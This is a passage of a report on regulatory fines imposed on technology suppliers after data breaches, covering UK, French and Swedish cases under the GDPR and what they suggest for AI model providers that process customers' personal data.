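# Regulatory fines on technology suppliers after breaches, and what they imply for AI vendors

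## How suppliers came to answer directly to regulators

Hospitals, banks and pension schemes rely on technology suppliers to run their systems and hold much of the personal data in them. When weak security at a supplier exposes that data or stops the service, the supplier, the customer or both must answer for it. For a long time, data protection law let regulators penalise only the customer. That changed in the United States in 2013 and in Europe in 2018, and regulators have since issued decisions against suppliers. AI vendors now sell to the same customers, often through the same suppliers, so these decisions may already indicate what regulators will expect of AI vendors.

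A hospital might keep its patient records in software that it rents. The software company stores the records on a cloud host's servers. It also sends some of the text to a model provider, a company that develops an AI model and supplies it to others, so that the model can draft discharge letters. In European and British data protection law, the hospital is the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data. The software company is a processor because it handles the data on the hospital's behalf. The cloud host and the model provider are sub-processors, which are processors engaged by another processor. American health-privacy law uses the term business associate for a supplier that handles patient data for a healthcare provider or insurer.

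These roles depend on purpose and have little to do with size or technical skill. *A guide to controllers and processors*, from the UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), says that a company that has no purpose of its own and acts only on a client's instructions is likely to be a processor, even if it makes some technical decisions. An older ICO handbook, *The Guide to Data Protection* (2017), gives the example of a government department that decides to help people in fuel poverty and to find them through benefit records. The contractor that matches the records is a processor, even if it chooses its own software.

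A processor can become a controller without meaning to. Under Article 28(10) of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), a processor counts as a controller for any processing whose purposes and means it determines. A model provider that only returns draft letters would be a processor. If it decided on its own account to train its next model on those letters, it would be a controller for the training, because it would have chosen the purpose.

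### Liability by contract

Before 2018, a British processor was responsible for the security of its customers' data only through its contracts with them. Section 4 of the *Data Protection Act 1998* required the controller to follow the Act's principles, the seventh of which concerned security. Under the Act's first schedule, *The data protection principles*, a controller that outsourced work had to choose a processor with sufficient guarantees about its security and take reasonable steps to check that the processor kept to them. The controller also needed a written contract in which the processor agreed to act only on the controller's instructions and to accept security obligations equivalent to the controller's own. According to the ICO's 2017 handbook, processors were "not directly subject to the Act".

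On 10 September 2011, a member of the public found pension files spilling out of a recycling bin outside a supermarket in South Queensferry, near Edinburgh. Scottish Borders Council had hired a company to copy the records onto CDs, and the company had then put about 1,600 paper files into bins at two supermarkets. The ICO fined the council £250,000. It could not fine the company because its power to impose penalties, then capped at £500,000, covered only controllers. The ICO's press release, preserved by WiredGov as *Council fined £250,000 after employee records found in supermarket car park* (2012), explained that a customer that outsources remains "legally responsible" for the data.

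The council appealed, and the First-tier Tribunal, which hears appeals against the ICO, cancelled the fine in its *Decision Notice* (2013). According to *Monetary penalties* (2013), on the legal blog Information Rights and Wrongs, the tribunal agreed that the council had seriously breached its duties, because its arrangement with the company rested largely on informal assurances. But the ICO could impose a fine only for a breach of a kind likely to cause substantial damage or distress, and the tribunal thought the ICO had assessed the company's dumping instead of the council's own breach, which was the poor contract. The tribunal considered the dumping "a surprising outcome, not a likely one" from a specialist contractor that had worked for the council for 25 to 30 years. According to Hogan Lovells' *UK Council Successfully Appeals ICO Fine Arising from Processor Breach*, the council did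 not know that the company had changed its disposal practices in 2008 and no longer had secure destruction in place.

So nobody paid a penalty. The company that threw the files away had no statutory duty to keep them secure. The ICO could pursue only the council, which had that duty but had not thrown the files away. The ICO therefore had to argue that the council's bad contract was dangerous in itself, and the facts of this case did not support that argument.

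### What the GDPR changed

The GDPR, which took effect in May 2018, kept the required contract between controller and processor and added duties that apply directly to processors. When the UK left the EU, it retained its own version, the UK GDPR, which is nearly identical for the purposes of this report. Five articles matter most for suppliers.

Article 28 keeps the old contractual model but makes it stricter. The customer may use only processors that offer sufficient guarantees, and the contract must require the processor to act on documented instructions, submit to audits, and delete or return the data when the service ends. A processor needs the customer's written authorisation to bring in a sub-processor, and must impose the same obligations on it by contract. If the cloud host in the example fails to meet those obligations, the software company remains fully liable to the hospital.

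Article 32 broke with the past by placing the duty to keep data secure on "the controller and the processor". Each must make its security "appropriate to the risk", which depends on how likely and how serious any harm to people would be. The company may also consider the nature of the processing, the cost of protection and the state of the art. Most fines on suppliers depend on this Article 32 standard, which is deliberately open-ended. Its examples of suitable measures are encryption, pseudonymisation (replacing names with codes), the ability to restore data after an incident, and regular testing of security measures. It sets no rules for passwords or for how quickly a company must install a security patch.

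Under Article 33(2), a processor that becomes aware of a breach must tell the controller without undue delay. The controller must then notify the regulator, where feasible within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the risk to individuals is high, the controller must tell them too. A breach at a supplier with hundreds of customers may therefore lead to hundreds of separate notifications, even though the supplier does not have to notify the regulator.

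Article 82 gives the patient a right to compensation, but a processor is liable in fewer cases than its customer, the controller. Any controller involved in unlawful processing is liable for the damage it causes. A processor is liable only if it broke an obligation specifically directed to processors, or acted outside or against the controller's lawful instructions. Where both are responsible, each owes the patient the whole sum and can recover the other's share afterwards. According to the ICO's *What responsibilities and liabilities do processors have in their own right?*, a hospital that has paid for a cloud host's failings may claim the money back from the software company, which may then claim it from the cloud host.

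Article 83 governs fines. For breaches of the articles on contracts, security and notification, the UK maximum is £8.7 million or, for an undertaking (the whole corporate group), 2% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The maximum rises to £17.5 million or 4% for breaches of the basic principles and for defying a regulator's order. The regulator must weigh several factors, including the "degree of responsibility" of the controller or processor. In Pinsent Masons' *Processor fine proposed in UK GDPR first*, Malcolm Dowden, a lawyer at the firm, took this to mean that the ICO may in a suitable case fine only the processor.

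Customers remained liable too. The ICO tells controllers, in *What responsibilities and liabilities do controllers have when using a processor?*, that they may face orders, compensation claims and fines whatever their contract with the processor provides. The ICO first fined a processor under the UK GDPR in March 2025, almost seven years after processors became directly liable. It announced the penalty of £3.07 million on a supplier of software to the National Health Service (NHS) in *Advanced Computer Software Group Limited* (2025). Authorities in the EU had penalised processors earlier, according to Clifford Chance's *ICO fines processor after inadequate security measures lead to widespread disruption* (2025).

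The United States had already done this in health care. Congress passed a law in 2009 making business associates directly liable, and a 2013 rule from HHS, the federal health department, specified which provisions apply to them, including the department's entire Security Rule. Crowell & Moring's *Final HIPAA Rules Clarifies Direct Liability of Business Associates and Subcontractors* (2013) notes that the rule also applies to their subcontractors, so the cloud host in the example would be covered too.

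### Fines, reprimands, orders and settlements

A case against a supplier can end in several ways, some of which give other companies much more to read. The British procedure is easiest to follow in draft guidance that the ICO (2025) published for consultation in October.

Before imposing a fine, the ICO must send the company a notice of intent that gives its reasons and indicates the amount, and allow at least 21 days for a response. An official who is not leading the case then decides whether the evidence shows an infringement on the balance of probabilities, and whether a fine is appropriate. If the official decides to impose a fine, the ICO issues a penalty notice, which sets out the fine and the reasons for it. The company may appeal to the tribunal against the notice, or against the amount alone.

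A reprimand also contains a finding of infringement, on the same standard of proof, but it does not oblige the company to pay or do anything. The ICO generally reserves reprimands for less serious cases. A company has no statutory right to appeal a reprimand, so to challenge one it has to ask a court for permission to seek judicial review. It may have reason to do so, because the ICO can count an uncorrected infringement against the company when setting a fine later.

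A corrective order, called an enforcement notice in the UK, governs a company's future conduct. The ICO specifies what the company must do or stop doing, normally with at least 28 days to comply, and the company can appeal. An order may accompany a fine or replace one. The most severe orders can ban processing altogether, which could be worse for a supplier than any fine because it would cut off every customer of the affected service at once.

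Settlements are harder to classify. In the UK, a settlement can still end in a penalty notice with published reasons, as it did for Advanced, but the company receives a lower fine. Privacy Laws & Business' *ICO consults on discounts for early settlement* reports that under the ICO's draft, the discount could reach 40% for a company that settles before the notice of intent, falling to 30% and then 20% at later stages. American regulators often settle instead of making a finding. JD Supra reported that in May 2019 a business associate agreed to pay $100,000 and follow a corrective action plan to resolve unproven allegations. A consent order is a settlement of this kind, and it binds a company to stated practices with or without a payment. Its terms can set out in detail what the company must do from then on but include little about what the law required of it before.

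### What a decision is worth as precedent

Neither the ICO's decisions nor the tribunal's ruling on the council's pension files is a precedent in the legal sense, a ruling that later courts must follow. Information Rights and Wrongs remarked at the time that there would be no binding precedent until someone took a penalty case to a higher level.

A settled decision has even less weight, because no judge will examine it. Clifford Chance notes that Advanced got its lower fine on condition that it did not appeal. No court has therefore tested the ICO's reading of Article 32 in that case. The pension files case suggests how much an appeal can change. The ICO had said in its press release that the council put no contract in place. The tribunal found that there was a contract, though it was inadequate and only partly in writing. It rejected the fine because it did not think the contract's defects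 were likely to cause substantial damage or distress. If the council had settled, other councils would have taken the ICO's version as the law.

Still, the ICO's decisions are useful to a company working out what to spend on security, because it cares more about what the ICO will do next than about what binds a court. According to Clifford Chance, the ICO judged Advanced's security against government guidance, international standards and its own previous penalty notices. A decision against one company therefore becomes part of the standard for judging the next, without any court's involvement. The ICO also publishes its decisions with other companies in mind. John Edwards, then Information Commissioner, said he had announced the provisional decision against Advanced because he saw a "duty" to help other organisations secure their systems.

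There are few decisions to learn from, and the ICO chooses which cases produce them. Under its *Data Protection Fining Guidance*, it has discretion over whether to issue a penalty notice. In 2025/26 it issued eight penalty notices and two enforcement notices under the UK GDPR, and formally investigated only 2% of the breach reports it received, according to Bishop, Llewellyn and colleagues in *The ICO at a turning point*. A supplier that has never been fined therefore cannot conclude that the ICO approves of its practices. Past decisions may also be a poor guide to future ones, because Parliament has legislated to replace the ICO with a board-governed Information Commission, which could set different priorities.

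The value of these decisions to a model provider depends on how far they clarify the open wording of Article 32. An engineer can't check whether security is "appropriate to the risk", but can check whether every externally accessible account requires multi-factor authentication. The attackers in the Advanced case came in through an account that lacked it. Model providers also have accounts and servers, so a rule of that kind applies to them easily. But they also have models, which may retain pieces of their training data or disclose a patient's details in response to a cleverly worded request. Are the standards in the decisions against suppliers precise enough to apply to model providers, and if so, to how much of what they do?

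## The security failings for which suppliers have been fined

Article 32 lets suppliers choose their own security measures, so a regulator has to decide, usually after an attack, whether those measures were good enough. In decisions from 2025 and 2026, British, French and Swedish regulators judged them against government guidance, technical standards and, quite often, the supplier's own internal records.

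### The Article 32 test

Regulators look for different evidence on each of the four considerations in Article 32. The state of the art means the protection that other organisations could and did use at the time, and regulators look for evidence of it in guidance from security agencies, standards bodies and software makers. On cost, a regulator may ask how large the company is and whether it had already bought the tool it failed to use. The nature of the processing covers what data the company holds, about whom, how much of it and for what purpose. The risk to people includes harm from losing access to data, as when a hospital can't open its records and patients may suffer even though nothing was stolen.

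The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) put these considerations in order in *VB v Natsionalna agentsia za prihodite* (2023), usually cited as C-340/21. In July 2019 the media revealed that hackers had broken into the Bulgarian tax authority's systems and that personal data had appeared on the internet. The attack affected more than six million people, and several hundred of them sued. The case arose from one of these claims, for about €510. The tax authority was a controller, but Article 32 places the same security duty on processors.

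The Court divided the test into two stages. A national court must first identify the risks of a breach that the processing creates and how a breach could affect people. It must then decide whether the company's measures suit those risks, given the state of the art, the cost and the nature of the processing. The company has some discretion over which measures to use. The court must still examine how the company applied them and their effect in practice, not just what the company intended, so a good written policy is little help to a company that never followed it.

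### From login to ransomware at Advanced

Advanced sold software for patient records, care planning and staff management to health and care providers. In 2022 its health and care division handled data on an estimated 25 to 30 million people. The ICO's *Penalty Notice* (2025) against the company includes a timeline that is precise almost to the second.

At 8:50 p.m. on 2 August 2022, an attacker logged in to Staffplan, one of the division's older products, through Citrix, a program for accessing servers remotely. The login required only a username and password. Investigators never found out how the attacker obtained them.

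About five and a half hours later, the attacker probably ran a file that exploited Zerologon, a flaw in the part of Windows that checks users' identities on a company network. The flaw lets an intruder skip that check and gain administrator rights over a domain, a group of computers under common control. With those rights, the attacker spent the next day moving through Advanced's domains, switching off antivirus software and downloading tools for copying data out. At 2:05 a.m. on 4 August, about 29 hours after the first login, the attacker launched ransomware, which encrypts files so that their owner will pay to get them back. The attack infected roughly 395 computers and other devices, and the attacker took about 19 gigabytes of data.

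The stolen data concerned 79,404 living people. For 41,196 of them, it included data in the GDPR's special categories, which include health, ethnicity and religion. For 890, it included details of how to get into their homes.

The theft affected 16 British customers, while the outage cut off some 658 customers from products for between 18 and 284 days, depending on the product. Oxford Health, an NHS trust, declared a critical incident and still lacked its most important patient record system at the end of September. The ICO received no complaints from individuals and acknowledged that it had no evidence that any had actually been harmed. It relied on the potential for harm and on reports that health services had been delayed or had gone back to paper records.

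Advanced had no multi-factor authentication on Staffplan's remote access, one of three failings that made the attack easier. A password was enough to log in, without a second check such as a code from a phone. Two other products, Adastra and Carenotes, did have multi-factor authentication, and they held about 95% of the division's personal data. But the attacker could reach the entire health and care environment from Staffplan, so this protection was less useful than one might expect from that percentage.

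Advanced also failed to scan the division's systems regularly for known flaws. It had bought an automated scanning tool and used it on its corporate network, but in the health and care division it had run only two scans, both of web applications, in April and May 2022. It commissioned penetration tests, in which testers try to break in, but these were infrequent, and some had found weaknesses that the attacker later used.

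The remaining failing was in patching. Microsoft released a fix for the Zerologon flaw on 11 August 2020, and the US standards agency NIST gave the flaw the maximum severity score of 10. In September 2020 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned that attackers were already exploiting it. Advanced did some patching in response but kept no accurate record, so almost two years later it could not say whether the affected server had the fix. Nobody could check afterwards, because Advanced had patched the servers while restoring them, which overwrote the evidence. The ICO still found a breach of Article 32, based on the forensic investigators' view that the attacker had probably used Zerologon, the disorganised patching, and the lack of any proof that the fix was in place.

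### How the ICO applied the test

The ICO used published standards and guidance to judge the state of the art. The NCSC advises organisations to scan their infrastructure at least once a month. Cyber Essentials, a British certification scheme for basic security, requires companies to install patches for critical and high-risk flaws within 14 days of release. Under the international standard ISO 27002, which is less exact, organisations should learn of technical flaws in good time, assess their exposure and deal with the risk. On multi-factor authentication, the ICO cited Citrix guidance from 2016, NCSC guidance from 2018, Cyber Essentials and its own advice on passwords.

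None of these documents is law, but they gave the ICO definite standards against which to judge Advanced's conduct, and Advanced fell well short of them. Its health and care environment had no Cyber Essentials Plus certificate, but its corporate network did, so the company would have found it hard to argue that it could not meet that standard.

Cost was no defence either. Advanced already used the scanning software, and it had a tested system for multi-factor authentication by May 2021. It held back from introducing that system partly because it planned to replace the older products and partly because it thought customers would object. The case is therefore little guide to how far a small supplier could rely on cost. The ICO wrote that organisations of all sizes should budget for these controls, but that it expected higher standards of a company as large as Advanced than of a much smaller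 one.

Advanced hosted medical records, including those of vulnerable adults and children, and hosting was central to its business. The government lists health among the country's critical infrastructure sectors, and the ICO expected Advanced to know that an outage could delay treatment. Advanced argued that multi-factor authentication was harder in this setting because some users were part-time cleaners or contract staff without company devices. The ICO accepted that this may have added some complexity but considered the measure achievable.

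The ICO called all the missing measures "fundamental". Advanced's failings would have been hard to defend even at a company that held no medical records, so the ICO did not have to decide how much more security those records need than, say, a retailer's customer list.

### Detecting an intruder and responding

Even good defences sometimes let an attacker in, and regulators also expect a supplier to notice when that happens. Capita runs pension schemes and other services for large organisations. An attacker got into its network on 22 March 2023, and the company realised nine days later that it was the victim of ransomware. The attacker took data on more than 6.6 million people. The ICO's *Penalty Notice* (2025) against two Capita companies found that they had not stopped the intruder from spreading through the network and had not responded effectively to alerts. The two companies agreed to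 pay a total of £14 million.

An intruder usually spreads through privilege escalation, which means gaining more powerful rights than the first account they used had, and lateral movement, which means going from one computer to another. A company can make both harder by giving administrators separate accounts for ordinary computers, for servers and for the central systems that control everyone's access, so that an intruder who steals one account can't use it everywhere. The ICO found that Capita did not separate its administrator accounts, and dated this failing from 25 May 2018, the day the GDPR took effect.

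Capita's security software raised a serious alert, but the company did not respond effectively for 58 hours. The team that handled alerts often had only one analyst per shift. Capita's evidence to the ICO showed that it had consistently missed its own targets for response times since at least September 2022. The ICO therefore dated this second infringement from 1 September, almost seven months before the attack.

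A company's own targets are convenient evidence against it because it can hardly call them unreasonable. They are less reliable for comparing companies, since a company with strict targets will miss them more often than one with lax targets. The ICO also set out industry standards for both failings, so its case did not depend only on Capita's own targets.

The Capita decision also shows that the test is no easier for processors than for controllers. Capita plc was the controller for data on about 214,000 of the people affected, and its pensions subsidiary was a processor for data on 5.7 million. Both companies relied on the same security measures, and the ICO found both in breach of Article 32. It also found that Capita plc had broken Article 5(1)(f), the general principle that controllers must keep personal data secure.

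The Swedish data protection authority, IMY, has fined two suppliers that could not detect intruders in real time. One was Miljödata, whose software Swedish municipalities, regions and businesses use to manage sick leave and rehabilitation. On 20 August 2025 an attacker broke into one of its servers by SQL injection, which means entering database commands where the software expects ordinary input. According to Rijo's *Swedish regulator fines Miljödata SEK 1.8 million over security shortcomings* (2026), over the next three days the attacker gained the highest rights in the system, moved between servers and, during the night to 23 August, encrypted several of them and extracted data. Miljödata's monitoring, which was mainly for checking performance and availability, raised no alarm until that afternoon, when the services began to show errors. By the company's count, the attack affected about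 2.2 million people.

IMY fined Miljödata even though the company already had two-factor authentication on its internal services and separate accounts for different privileged roles, which are versions of the controls that Advanced and Capita lacked. Miljödata also had a tool for detecting suspicious activity on its computers, but the attacker got past that too.

The other supplier was Sportadmin, which provides communication services to sports clubs and discovered an attack on 16 January 2025. *Swedish SA*, a summary from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, describes similar problems. Sportadmin had no system for detecting intrusions in real time and no routines for finding gaps in its existing protection, according to the summary. Thyrén (2026), in *IMY beslutar om 6 miljoner i sanktionsavgift efter omfattande dataintrång*, notes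 that the company acted mainly as a processor, though partly as a controller.

IMY faulted suppliers in January and again in September 2026 for lacking real-time monitoring, although Article 32 does not include it among its examples of suitable measures. A supplier that holds sensitive data on many Swedes would now be taking a considerable risk by operating without it.

### Weaknesses that suppliers knew about or could have found

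Miljödata's other failing was installing vulnerable software without checking it. The attacker got in through a support component of a firewall product, which the company had put on the server about a week earlier. The version was out of date and had a critical flaw. According to Rijo, information about the flaw had been on the vendor's website for more than a year. Miljödata replied that it had never explicitly approved the version and had no reason to expect an old release of an expensive product from a reputable supplier. IMY still found its checks inadequate. Comparing the version number with the vendor's published warnings would probably have been enough, and would have cost very little.

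Nexpublica, a French software company, had been warned more directly. Its software manages the files of people who use social services, including local disability support offices. In November 2022, users of its portal found that they could open documents about other people. The French regulator, the CNIL, fined the company €1.7 million in December 2025. *Data security* (2025), the CNIL's statement on the case, attributed most of the flaws to ignorance of basic security principles. Several audit reports had already identified the flaws, but the company fixed them only after the breaches. The CNIL considered the failings worse because Nexpublica specialised in IT.

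Hogan Lovells' *Overview of the CNIL's deliberations in 2025* (2026) reports that Nexpublica used the SHA-1 algorithm for digital signatures, although the French cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, had abandoned it in 2017. The company also used a related algorithm, SHA-256, to store passwords. Both are hash functions, which turn data into a short code that is hard to reverse. SHA-256 is sound for many purposes, but it is fast, so a thief who has stolen the codes can quickly test many guesses at each password. Engineers designed other functions, such as bcrypt and Argon2, to be slow for this reason.

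It is not entirely clear whether the CNIL fined Nexpublica as a controller or as a processor. The EDPB's *Data breach* summary lists the company as the controller, but its customers reported the breaches to the CNIL, and reporting is the controller's job. Article 32 applies to both roles, but the decision is a slightly less certain example of a regulator fining a processor.

Other suppliers had also known about their problems. The EDPB reports that Sportadmin had long known about certain weaknesses and had worked on them, but IMY did not think it had done enough. Advanced had rated its poor vulnerability scanning as one of the most urgent security risks to its IT infrastructure, and the ICO cited that knowledge when it found the company negligent.

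### Did the regulators reason from hindsight?

All these cases began with a breach, so the regulators knew what had gone wrong before they started looking for failings. Once an investigator knows which account an attacker used, weak protection on that account looks like an obvious mistake, even if the company had thousands of other accounts to protect.

In C-340/21, a case referred by a Bulgarian court, the CJEU ruled that a successful attack by outsiders is not enough to show that security was inadequate. The Court reasoned that the GDPR sets up a system for managing risk and does not claim to eliminate breaches. It added that controllers' duty to demonstrate that their measures are appropriate would make no sense if every breach proved the opposite. According to the CJEU's press release on the case, *Cybercrime* (2023), courts across the EU must follow the ruling when the same issue arises.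 British courts may take it into account but are not bound by it, because the UK left the EU before the ruling.

To check the decisions against the ruling, we can ask whether the regulator could have made the same finding the day before the attack, using evidence that already existed. For most of the main findings, it could have. The guidance on multi-factor authentication was years old when the attacker logged in to Staffplan, and Advanced had a working system that it had not switched on. Capita had been missing its targets for months. Nexpublica already had its audit reports, and the flaw in Miljödata's firewall component was public knowledge. IMY's *Beslut efter tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen* found Sportadmin's measures inadequate both before the attack and at the time of it.

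Some of the regulators' reasoning is weaker. On patching, the ICO wrote that Advanced had been unable to keep its systems secure "as demonstrated by the Incident". On its own, that would be inferring inadequate security from the breach itself, which the CJEU ruled out. The ICO had other evidence, chiefly the lack of records, but it could not establish that the server was unpatched. It also dated the whole infringement from May 2018, more than two years before Microsoft released the Zerologon fix. In the redacted public notice, most of the dated evidence about Advanced's own conduct comes from 2020 or later. The judgment that Miljödata's detection tool was not resilient enough was much easier to make after an attacker had defeated it.

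The missing patch records also make it important who bears the burden of proof. The CJEU held that a controller facing a compensation claim must prove that its security was appropriate. If the same rule applied to a processor facing a fine, Advanced would have had to show that it had installed the patch, and the ICO could have relied on its failure to show this. But the Court did not decide who bears the burden when a regulator fines a processor, and it based its ruling on three articles of the GDPR, two of which place duties only on controllers.

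Hogan Lovells' main complaint is that the CNIL doesn't give companies fair warning, because it turns non-binding recommendations into rules and then punishes companies for breaking them. The firm's best example is a case decided eight days after Nexpublica's, against another company that had stored passwords with SHA-256. The company pointed out that ANSSI's own guide described that family of functions as suitable at first glance, before qualifying the statement. The CNIL replied that the guide's overall meaning was clear enough. Hogan Lovells argues that a regulator should not impose a penalty based on a non-binding text whose meaning is open to debate. Capita similarly told the ICO that the law lacked certainty, though it later admitted the infringements in full.

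None of the suppliers here was fined for a near miss, such as scanning every six weeks instead of every four or installing a critical patch on day 20 instead of by day 14, which weakens this objection. Advanced ran no regular scans in the relevant division, and its 14-day deadline for installing the Zerologon patch had passed in August 2020. The decisions show what is plainly too little, but not whether a supplier that narrowly misses a published yardstick has broken the law.

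Hogan Lovells also warns that this kind of enforcement may discourage companies from looking for problems. In one case it discusses, the CNIL treated a company's negligence as more serious because the company's own audits had revealed defects at its data suppliers. Without the audits, nobody could have accused the company of ignoring their findings, and the same could be said of Nexpublica. But a technology supplier would gain little by avoiding audits, because Article 32 lists regular testing as a security measure. The ICO found Advanced in breach for failing to scan, and IMY criticised Sportadmin for having no routine for finding gaps. The danger for a supplier lies in commissioning an audit and then not fixing the problems it finds.

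A harder problem is that regulators mostly examine suppliers that have already suffered a breach. If investigators searched any large software company as thoroughly as the ICO searched Advanced, they would probably find an unscanned server or a late patch. Penalty notices can't show how common such lapses are among suppliers that nobody has attacked. They also leave out suppliers that were breached but satisfied the regulator that their security had been adequate. The CJEU's ruling guarantees suppliers the right to make that defence, but these decisions include no example of it succeeding.

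### The failings and their yardsticks

The table groups the failings by type. Where the benchmark for a failing comes from the supplier's own records, another company would have to use the equivalent from its own.

| Failing | Yardstick | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Remote access with only a password | NCSC guidance (2018), Cyber Essentials, Citrix guidance (2016), ICO password guidance | Advanced |
| No regular search for security flaws | NCSC advice to scan at least monthly; ISO 27002; Article 32's own reference to regular testing | Advanced, Sportadmin |
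| Late, missing or unrecorded patches | Cyber Essentials limit of 14 days for critical and high-risk flaws; ISO 27002 | Advanced, Nexpublica |
| Installing outdated software without adequate checks | Warnings on the vendor's website | Miljödata |
| Administrator accounts not separated | Industry standards on limiting an intruder's movement | Capita |
| No real-time detection of intruders | IMY's view of what the risk required | Miljödata, Sportadmin |
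| Slow response to alerts | The company's own response targets; industry standards | Capita |
| Outdated or unsuitable cryptography | Guidance from ANSSI and the CNIL | Nexpublica |
| Known weaknesses left in place | The company's own audits and risk ratings | Nexpublica, Sportadmin, Advanced |

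## Penalties for keeping or using customers' data beyond instructions

A supplier with good security can still break data protection law by keeping data it should have deleted, or by using data for something its customer never asked for. To prove this, a regulator compares what the supplier did with what the customer told it to do, and doesn't have to settle how much security would have been enough. The CNIL has penalised two suppliers for going beyond their instructions: Dedalus Biologie in 2022 and Mobius Solutions in December 2025. Both cases began when customers' data turned up online.

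### The duties besides security

Under Article 29 of the GDPR, a processor may process personal data only on the controller's instructions or when the law requires it. Processing includes copying or storing a file, even if nobody opens the copy.

Under Article 28(3)(g) of the GDPR, the contract must require the supplier to delete or return the customer's data at the end of the service, as the customer chooses, and to delete any remaining copies. A supplier could argue that keeping the data therefore breaches only the contract and not the GDPR itself, but Mobius tried a version of this argument and lost.

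Article 30(2) requires a processor to keep a written record of the work it does for its customers. The record must name the customers and any sub-processors, and describe the kinds of processing, any transfers of data to other countries and, in general terms, the security measures.

### Mobius Solutions and Deezer's data

Mobius is an Israeli company that sells marketing software under the name Optimove. The French music streaming service Deezer used it from December 2016 to December 2020 to group listeners and target advertising campaigns at them. In April 2019, Mobius employees copied data on Deezer's users, without anonymising it, from the systems that run the live service to a non-production environment, the kind that developers use for testing. According to the CNIL, Mobius used the copy to improve the performance of its own advertising platform. PPC Land's *French regulator fines Israeli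 marketing platform €1M for processor violations* gives a detailed chronology.

The contract ended on 1 December 2020, but Mobius kept the copy. The data leaked between 31 October and 5 November 2022 and then appeared for sale on the dark web. They covered more than 46 million people, 9.8 million of them in France, and included email addresses, dates of birth, favourite artists and clicks on the pause button. Deezer reported the breach to the CNIL on 10 November and identified Mobius, its former supplier, as the probable source. Mobius did not delete the copy until 1 October 2023.

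Mobius offered two explanations that do not fit together well. It said three employees had copied the data without its knowledge, and that it found out only when Deezer reported the leak. The CNIL still held Mobius responsible, because the data was in its own environment, alongside other customers' data. Mobius also said the copying could count as performing the contract, because improving its service in general would benefit Deezer. But the contract gave Mobius "no rights to this data" and prohibited any use besides the agreed services. According to PPC Land, the CNIL's sanctions committee thought the second explanation suggested that Mobius might have broken Article 29 deliberately.

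Many suppliers, including model providers, would like to improve their products with customers' data, so the committee's answer on this point matters well beyond advertising. The committee considered it irrelevant whether Deezer would have used the improved service. The contract was still running when Mobius's employees made the copy, but this did not help Mobius because no instruction from Deezer covered the copy. A supplier that wants to use customers' data for product development therefore needs a contract clause or an instruction that allows it, even if it hopes to serve the customer better.

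The CNIL could perhaps have treated Mobius as a controller when it used Deezer's data to improve its own platform, since that looks very much like a purpose of Mobius's own. Mobius would then have needed a legal basis for that use and could have faced a higher maximum fine. The CNIL instead treated Mobius as a processor throughout, which was simpler to prove because the CNIL had to show only that Mobius had used the data without Deezer's instructions.

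The missing record of processing was a less serious matter. Mobius argued that its contract and data protection addendum already contained the necessary information, but they contained only some of it. They lacked, for instance, the contact details of Deezer's data protection officer, and Mobius admitted that it kept no formal register. The GDPR exempts some companies with fewer than 250 employees, but Mobius, which had 238, did not qualify because its processing was more than occasional and put people's rights at risk. A register might not have prevented anything here, since employees who copy data without telling anyone are unlikely to record it.

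The CNIL did not find Mobius in breach of Article 32, even though Inside Privacy's *French CNIL Imposes €1M GDPR Fine on Israeli Ad Tech Firm* notes that the copy sat in an insecure environment. The CNIL did not explain in its announcement how the thieves got in, and it did not need to, because Mobius had already broken Article 29 by April 2019 and Article 28 by the end of 2020. The same evidence would have proved both violations even if nobody had stolen anything, so hindsight is much less of a problem here than in the security cases.

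### Jurisdiction over a supplier outside the EU

Mobius had no establishment in the EU and disputed the CNIL's power to fine it. It considered itself bound only indirectly, through its contract with Deezer. The CNIL relied on Article 3(2)(b), which extends the GDPR to a processor outside the EU if its processing relates to monitoring people's behaviour within the EU. Mobius denied that it built behavioural profiles, but it had grouped people by their listening habits so that Deezer could target them. The committee considered this profiling, even if the profiles covered only music.

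Mobius also asked the CNIL to stand aside out of international comity, the courtesy by which states respect one another's legal systems. It pointed out that the European Commission recognises Israeli data protection as adequate. The committee replied that the Commission's decision concerns only data transfers out of the EU, and that nobody had accused Mobius of an unlawful transfer. It added that comity is a non-binding custom and could not override powers that the GDPR confers.

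A company with an EU establishment can usually rely on the "one-stop shop", under which one national regulator leads any cross-border case. Mobius could not, so the CNIL acted alone on the processing in France. Other national regulators could presumably have done the same in their own countries.

The monitoring argument fits a marketing company better than it would fit some other suppliers. A foreign company that only stored patient records would be harder to reach this way, because storage alone isn't obviously monitoring. Collecting the fine is also difficult, and Inside Privacy observes that the CNIL did not explain how it would enforce it against a company with no presence in the EU.

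### Dedalus Biologie and the unfiltered export

Dedalus sold software to almost 3,000 private medical laboratories and a few dozen public ones. When two of them asked it to move their records to different software, it extracted more data than they had requested. According to Cooley's *Breach of Patients' Data Leads to Heavy Sanctions in France*, the company's tool could export only a laboratory's whole patient file and had no filter for selecting particular fields. Dedalus therefore could not have followed the laboratories' instructions with that tool.

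This extends Article 29 quite far into software design. The GDPR's duty to build privacy into a system from the start applies to controllers, so, as Cooley notes, the CNIL could not accuse Dedalus of breaking it. But a processor must follow the controller's instructions, and it breaches Article 29 if its tools make that impossible.

The CNIL also objected to a design choice by Cegedim Santé, a supplier of software to doctors. According to the EDPB's *Commercial prospecting*, doctors who belonged to the company's "observatory" could not view certain data without the software automatically downloading them into the patient's file, which let the company collect them as well. The CNIL considered this unlawful and fined the company €800,000.

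Dedalus offered after-sales support tickets as proof that the laboratories had approved the migration. Orrick's *French Data Protection Authority Fines Processor* (2022) reports that the CNIL rejected the tickets because they gave only an overview of what the support team had done. So a supplier needs a record of what the customer asked for, not just its own notes of the job. Dedalus would have struggled to supply one because its terms of sale and maintenance agreements lacked the clauses that Article 28 requires, which the CNIL treated as a further breach.

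During the migration, Dedalus also put the data on a server without encrypting them and had no automatic process for deleting them afterwards. Anyone on the internet could open part of the server without logging in. A file on almost 500,000 people ended up on an online forum. It included details of pregnancies, drug treatments and illnesses such as HIV and cancer.

Dedalus's €1.5 million fine covered the excess extraction, the contracts and the security failings together, so it doesn't show what the excess extraction alone would have cost the company. The CNIL's *Rapport annuel 2022* emphasises the security failings most in its account of the case. The Mobius decision is better evidence that a supplier can receive a large fine without any finding of inadequate security.

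### Who learns of a breach, and when

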